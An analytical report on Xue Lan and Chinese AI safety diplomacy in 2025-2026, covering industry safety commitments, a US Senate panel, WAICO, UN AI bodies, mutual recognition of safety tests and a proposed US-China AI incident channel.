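In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted WAIC's first plenary session on AI safety, where leading Chinese companies signed an updated set of safety commitments. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had signed the original set in December 2024, before CnAISDA existed. They did so through the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously, allow more outside oversight and support research on frontier risks. CAICT then asked them for details of how they were meeting these commitments.

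Xue later told an American audience that "we organized" the companies that signed the update, but those words are missing from the transcript I-AIIG published. He may have meant the institute or the network. In either case, CnAISDA brought the commitments to an international audience after the industry alliance had done the harder work of getting competitors to sign.

The original commitments were voluntary, and Concordia AI found that they put less emphasis on critical risk thresholds than those international companies made in Seoul in May 2024. An if-then commitment of the kind Xue endorsed in Science would specify which test result would make a company delay a model, which a promise to maintain a safety team does not.

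CnAISDA's next known substantive event was a closed meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure during WAIC on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people came, including foreign embassy officials and delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Yao described his team's progress on automated testing of frontier models, and a Shanghai researcher presented a scale for rating the maturity of safety practices. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capability, the subject of the index he presented the same day. Participants then discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards.

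The meeting covered testing in more depth than the Paris launch had, but the tests came from member institutions, and the university announced no joint evaluation or agreement. CnAISDA still described its role as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes. The Carnegie judgement has held up so far.

### The panel on Capitol Hill

In spring 2026, Xue made the case for cooperation to American politicians at a panel on existential AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in the Capitol. Xue and Zeng joined online from China, and the other panelists were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. I-AIIG dates the panel to 30 April and American outlets to 29 April because of the time difference. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that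 it was Wednesday evening in Washington and seven on Thursday morning in China.

Sanders asked whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue answered that it was trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He gave three reasons: the risks are so uncertain that people may not see them coming, AI changes much faster than governance does, and geopolitics makes it hard for the leading countries to design safeguards together.

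He then rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. Many leading companies are now American or Chinese, he said, but a disruptive innovation could bring others to the front. In his view, the real race is a global one to build models that perform well and are safe.

This changes who is racing but doesn't remove the danger. In the Science paper, Xue and his co-authors described companies as racing to match or exceed human abilities and warned that competition would lead them to cut corners. Three months after the panel, Xue also told a Chinese interviewer that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to develop the largest models. A contest limited to those two countries looks much like the one he had told the senator did not exist.

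His practical proposals depend less on that argument. In his full remarks, in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue accepted that the rivalry was real and asked for "safe zones" within it, where the two countries could develop safety standards and safety technology and agree on protocols. The institute's version specifies emergency protocols. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer countries build the skills to use AI. Emergency protocols look easiest to start with, because each side can tell the other about a dangerous incident without showing how its models work, while developing safety technology together immediately raises the dual-use problem.

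Criticism began before the panel met. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard (Responsible Statecraft, *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*). Fox News (2026) noted that Xue chairs a committee backed by the science ministry. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the channel that some of Sanders's worries deserved discussion, but not in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, objected that Sanders wanted to give China a say in American policy just after Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous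 fantasy.

Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American and Chinese scientists could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He said competition did not rule out cooperation to keep AI safe. On 11 May, shortly before the two presidents met, Sanders asked them in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* to let leading scientists share technical information and draw up red lines for AI.

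The critics were right that Xue is not a detached observer, given his official post and his institute's stated mission to support China's engagement abroad. His position is a reason to check his description of Chinese regulation, but it doesn't affect whether two rivals would both gain from an emergency protocol. Harrigan's complaint about reciprocity is stronger, because China guards its AI companies closely and Xue did not say what access it would offer in return for cooperation.

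### What he tells Chinese readers

At the end of July 2026, People's Daily published an interview with Xue, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He sorted AI's risks into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said the first two had already begun to appear, while systemic effects were only starting because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

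Xue said humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems and never delegate decisions that involve value judgements to them. He accepted the common description of AI as a partner, as long as it never becomes humanity's master. His most serious warning was about AI that repeatedly improves itself without human engineers, because nobody could know how capable it might become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. The Beijing statement's red line on self-improvement would also forbid this, so on this point he told the party's readers much the same as he had told foreign scientists two years earlier.

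Xue was more cautious about stopping AI development. He said that more people in the industry were asking whether to pause, but when the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he didn't answer and instead talked about the danger of AI improving itself. In Washington, Zeng had said that he, Xue and Tegmark supported a statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that they wanted to stop it.

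The larger differences concern the two governments. Xue told Americans that the two countries had shared interests, and he admitted that China's regulation had weaknesses. In People's Daily he said there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present, which made China's leadership all the more important. He also praised Xi's foresight and said no other country was as proactive in guiding AI. He could consistently believe that cooperation is desirable and that Washington is unlikely to offer it. But a Chinese academic has little freedom to criticise Xi in the party's newspaper, so the praise is weaker evidence of Xue's own views than his warning about loss of control.

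By the time the interview appeared, that warning was also politically safer. Xi had spoken at WAIC earlier in July, and DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech identified it as his first known mention of losing control of AI. The *Forum* also raised doubts about what Chinese leaders mean by human control, because an essay in the party's main theory journal had used the term broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. Xue uses both senses. Leaving value judgements to humans belongs to the broad one. A government could work towards that by requiring a judge or doctor to approve each important decision, but this would not stop a developer from letting an AI system train its own successor.

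## The United Nations, WAICO and the great powers: Xue Lan's 2026 proposals

Xue's essay of 8 October 2026, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (*Global AI Governance: Its Current State and Opportunities*), proposes a division of labour for handling AI's risks. It appeared on the news app of Shandong province's broadcaster. Xue argues that governments moved from agreeing on principles to building institutions during 2026, and that the contest is now about who writes the rules and how to enforce them.

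Xue's main complaint is that the world lacks a "middle layer" of institutions with both the legitimacy to make rules and the power to carry them out. The United Nations has legitimacy, because almost every country belongs to it, but it lacks resources, and its procedures may be too slow for AI. The four international AI summits so far have set agendas without binding anyone. Companies can regulate themselves flexibly, but they don't answer to the public for how they do it. Xue argues that adding more forums has only increased the overlap among them.

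He also thinks that AI governance is splitting into rival blocs. He writes that leading technological powers use export controls against competitors and sell complete packages of AI technology that lock in their allies. He doesn't name the United States in this passage, but the policies he describes are American. He accuses the EU of retreating under pressure from industry, because it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to the end of 2027. The AI divide is also widening. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and talent, and developers train their models mostly on English and a handful of other languages.

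Safety research has split along political lines too. Xue criticises the international network of AI safety institutes for being exclusive, and India for starting a separate network for the Global South. Each country tests frontier models in its own way, so nobody can compare their findings. He calls this a question of survival, now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find serious security flaws on their own.

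Much of this follows Beijing's positions. Xue presents Xi Jinping's July speech as a complete framework for AI governance and, like Chinese officials, he objects to countries that define national security too broadly. He attributes none of the fragmentation to China, although it has just added a forum of its own. His doubts about the UN's procedures are more independent, because China officially treats the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI.

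### The institute's work at the UN

The General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss it. Xue took part in a consultation for the Dialogue in March 2026. According to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026), he called the Dialogue timely and said that governance should prevent harm while leaving room for innovation. He also asked for "interoperability", meaning that countries should make their separate rules work together. Few governments would object to any of this. He developed his point about interoperability in October.

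The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. In a preliminary report released that day, the Scientific Panel concluded that AI's abilities were advancing faster than the world's ability to measure and govern them. I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, held an official side event on scientific cooperation, which I-AIIG (2026) says drew nearly 200 people. The speakers included Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the Scientific Panel; the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sits on I-AIIG's academic committee; and a senior Chinese diplomat.

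Xue said that excluding researchers because of their nationality damages science and everyone's interests. He repeated the call for "safe zones" that he had made on Capitol Hill, and asked for more money for research partnerships and exchanges, particularly with developing countries. He also wanted national AI safety research institutions to work more closely together. Song Haitao, a Shanghai researcher on the Scientific Panel, raised the more practical problem of getting scientists the access they need to frontier systems and computing power.

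The Global South Network on Trustworthy AI helped to organise the event, and the network's co-chair, Urvashi Aneja, spoke. This appears to be the Indian-backed network that Xue cited three months later as a sign of division, so its role in the event complicates his complaint about India. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes the network's purpose as helping researchers in Asia, Africa and Latin America evaluate AI in their own languages and conditions. That work fills a gap in the testing done elsewhere, and I-AIIG evidently found the network worth working with.

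I-AIIG held another session in New York on 23 September, during the General Assembly. Such events bring the institute together with delegates and panel members, but I-AIIG reports no UN decisions resulting from them.

### Three layers and the rules between them

Xue doesn't think one institution can govern AI, so in his essay he divides the work among several. The UN would concentrate on capacity building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use and regulate AI) and would lend its broad legitimacy to the whole system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and national research institutes would handle technical standards and the recognition of safety tests. The great powers would deal with highly sensitive matters in bilateral talks or small groups. "Interface rules" would connect these layers.

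Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai tests a new Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and finds that it gives dangerous help with making a pathogen. In Xue's design, ISO would have supplied the test method, and a research institute abroad would repeat the test. But unless the institutes have agreed on who is qualified to test and what score counts as dangerous, the second laboratory may reach a different conclusion, and the process could stall because nobody has the job of deciding between them.

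If the laboratories agree, the UN's Scientific Panel could use the result in its assessments, and UN trainers could teach officials in a country such as Kenya how to respond. But Xue asks, without answering, how a UN process would recognise an ISO standard. Without a rule for this, the Kenyan officials would have a foreign laboratory's claim that the model is dangerous but no UN finding to support restricting it.

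Beijing might also want to warn Washington privately, since publishing the details could help someone make the pathogen. The two governments would then need to know how bad a result must be before one warns the other. They would also need a rule on what to tell everyone else, because companies in Kenya may already be running the model. Xue asks how the results of great-power talks could become multilateral rules, and leaves that question open too.

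Xue admits that layers without interfaces would make the fragmentation worse, so his design depends on interfaces he hasn't written. He still calls the UN the "main channel," but the design gives it a smaller role than that phrase suggests. Developing countries would have a say on training but no part in the great powers' discussions of the most sensitive questions. That is hard to reconcile with Secretary-General António Guterres's remark in Shanghai, reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

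### WAICO and its first tasks

Xue hopes that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will help supply the missing middle layer. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the intergovernmental body in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania.

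SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists WAICO's 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Serbia, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU country. A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council may admit observers and create working groups, so WAICO could take up Xue's suggestions without a new treaty.

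WAICO has done little since July beyond gaining members, and is not known to have trained anyone or evaluated a model. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to do so and put the number of founding members at 38, according to the business outlet Yicai. He still spoke of preparations to set up the organisation.

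Xue suggests large-scale training in open-source models as one of two first tasks. This closely follows official plans, since capacity building is WAICO's declared priority and China has promised about 5,000 training opportunities through regional cooperation centres, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Xue thinks the programme can build on the worldwide popularity of Chinese open-source models, and that WAICO could measure the results. In the People's Daily interview that Pekingnology translated, he added that Chinese companies could win business by deploying AI and building infrastructure in the countries concerned.

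That commercial interest weakens his criticism of unnamed countries that, in his words, promote their own technology as empowerment while creating dependence. In his defence, a country can run a downloaded model without asking its developer, which it cannot do with a closed American one. But the country still depends on the developer for the next version. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models.

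Xue's other suggestion, mutual recognition of safety evaluations, goes beyond the official programme. In July, Xinhua described WAICO's three areas of work as capacity building, matching countries' needs with available technology, and supporting the UN, and said membership would not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. The spokesman's November remarks also focused on practical cooperation and capacity building, and did not mention safety tests. Xue, by contrast, wants WAICO's first working groups to cover the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control. A safety test that could keep a model off the market would be a constraint, so members would have to agree that it was necessary.

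### What mutual recognition would need

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of safety tests carried out in another. Xue considers this the area with the most international agreement and its political sensitivity manageable. Many people agree that tests should be comparable, but laboratories also have to agree on details that can reverse a test's result.

A hypothetical model gives a dangerous answer to any test question 5 per cent of the time. A laboratory in one country asks each question once and finds that the model fails about 5 per cent of them. A laboratory in another country asks each question ten times and counts it as failed if any answer is dangerous. If the attempts are independent, the expected failure rate there is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With a limit of 20 per cent, the model passes in the first country and fails in the second, although neither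 laboratory made a mistake.

The laboratories would also have to test the same version of the model, give it the same tools, and put similar effort into getting round its safeguards. The language of the tests matters too, because Ethiopia would learn little from tests in English and Chinese about how a model behaves in Amharic. In Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?*, Rachel Adams pointed out that AI systems fail differently in different places, yet testing before release is concentrated in rich regions and standard-setters have historically excluded developing countries.

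Getting access to the models is even harder. Any well-equipped laboratory can test an open-weight model, but users can remove its safeguards after downloading it, so a certificate for the original doesn't apply to altered copies. Outside testers need the company's permission to test a closed model, and they may need a version without the usual safeguards to test it thoroughly. WAICO has no authority over the American companies that make the leading closed models.

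An early WAICO arrangement would therefore mostly cover Chinese models. If only China and the United States can develop the largest models, as Xue has suggested, "mutual" recognition within WAICO would largely mean that other members accept Chinese test results. Laboratories in Brazil or Indonesia could reduce this problem by repeating a sample of the tests, if they had the staff, the computing power and the freedom to publish different results.

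There is a good safety case for trying. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, notes in the institute's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that studies have found the safeguards on some leading Chinese models easier to bypass than those on comparable Western models. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing. That would require Chinese laboratories to publish bad results about Chinese models, including models the government is promoting abroad.

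### Rival or complement to the UN?

WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) noted at its launch, and some critics see it as part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China can use WAICO to train officials, set technical standards and make its own approach seem normal, even if the organisation doesn't replace existing bodies. Members can then promote that approach elsewhere. Caster particularly worries about "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own digital space, which he says leaves governance largely free of human rights law.

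Before the agreement was signed, Arindrajit Basu (2026) similarly predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that China would build consensus inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Blablová also thinks China may gain a standing group of supporters there. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure that members adopt than through WAICO's documents.

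Xue called the idea that WAICO is meant to replace the UN in some areas "a complete misconception". He told People's Daily that the UN has 193 member states and can put moral pressure on a country that ignores its decisions, but that many issues also need concrete action, and there WAICO complements it. This has been the official line from the start. In 2025 Chinese officials called the planned body a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 governance initiative, so the UN's leadership was at least not openly hostile.

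The reply addresses whether WAICO would replace the UN, but not whether it would give China more influence within it. WAICO could support the UN's work and still help China win votes there, which is close to what Basu predicted. The essay has a better answer, which is that WAICO should earn trust gradually by providing professional, practical services that attract more countries. Whether it does will depend on details that are still unsettled or unpublished, such as who funds it and who leads the Secretariat.

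Membership in WAICO also does not prove that a government shares China's views. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions, but by the end of July dozens had joined WAICO. He also observed that these countries deal with several powers at once to get the technology they need, and that many see value in human rights safeguards. WAICO's promise not to restrict members' cooperation with others makes it easy for them to keep dealing with several powers.

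### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

At the great-power level, Xue expects China and the United States to begin by discussing a mechanism for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. He describes it as technical and non-political, but says it can build the most basic strategic trust. Harder subjects, such as managing competition, would come later.

The two governments were already moving in this direction. Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua's security centre, CISS. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on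 AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that they had discussed AI during trade consultations that it called constructive.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. According to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), the White House said the countries had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next high-level exchange due by November. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that there was no formal agreement on AI.

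Xue's essay came out about two weeks after that summit, so it cannot have been the source of the idea. He calls a meeting between the two presidents imminent, which may mean he wrote it before they met in Washington. On Capitol Hill in April, he had asked for emergency protocols, but no public evidence connects that request to the governments' decision. His wording in October, that the topic "looks" likely to come first, reads more like a forecast of the agenda than an attempt to change it.

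Xue's mechanism may also be broader than the one the governments described. Theirs was a channel for incidents, which suggests that something has already gone wrong. Xue writes of "risk information", which could include a worrying test result from a model that has harmed no one. In the pathogen example, his version could require a warning as soon as the laboratory confirmed its finding, while an incident channel might carry no warning until somebody misused the model. Earlier warnings are more useful, but they also reveal more about what a country's models can do, which makes the exchange more political than he suggests.

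In a speech on 10 November, Bessent moved somewhat closer to Xue's version. He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no official statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
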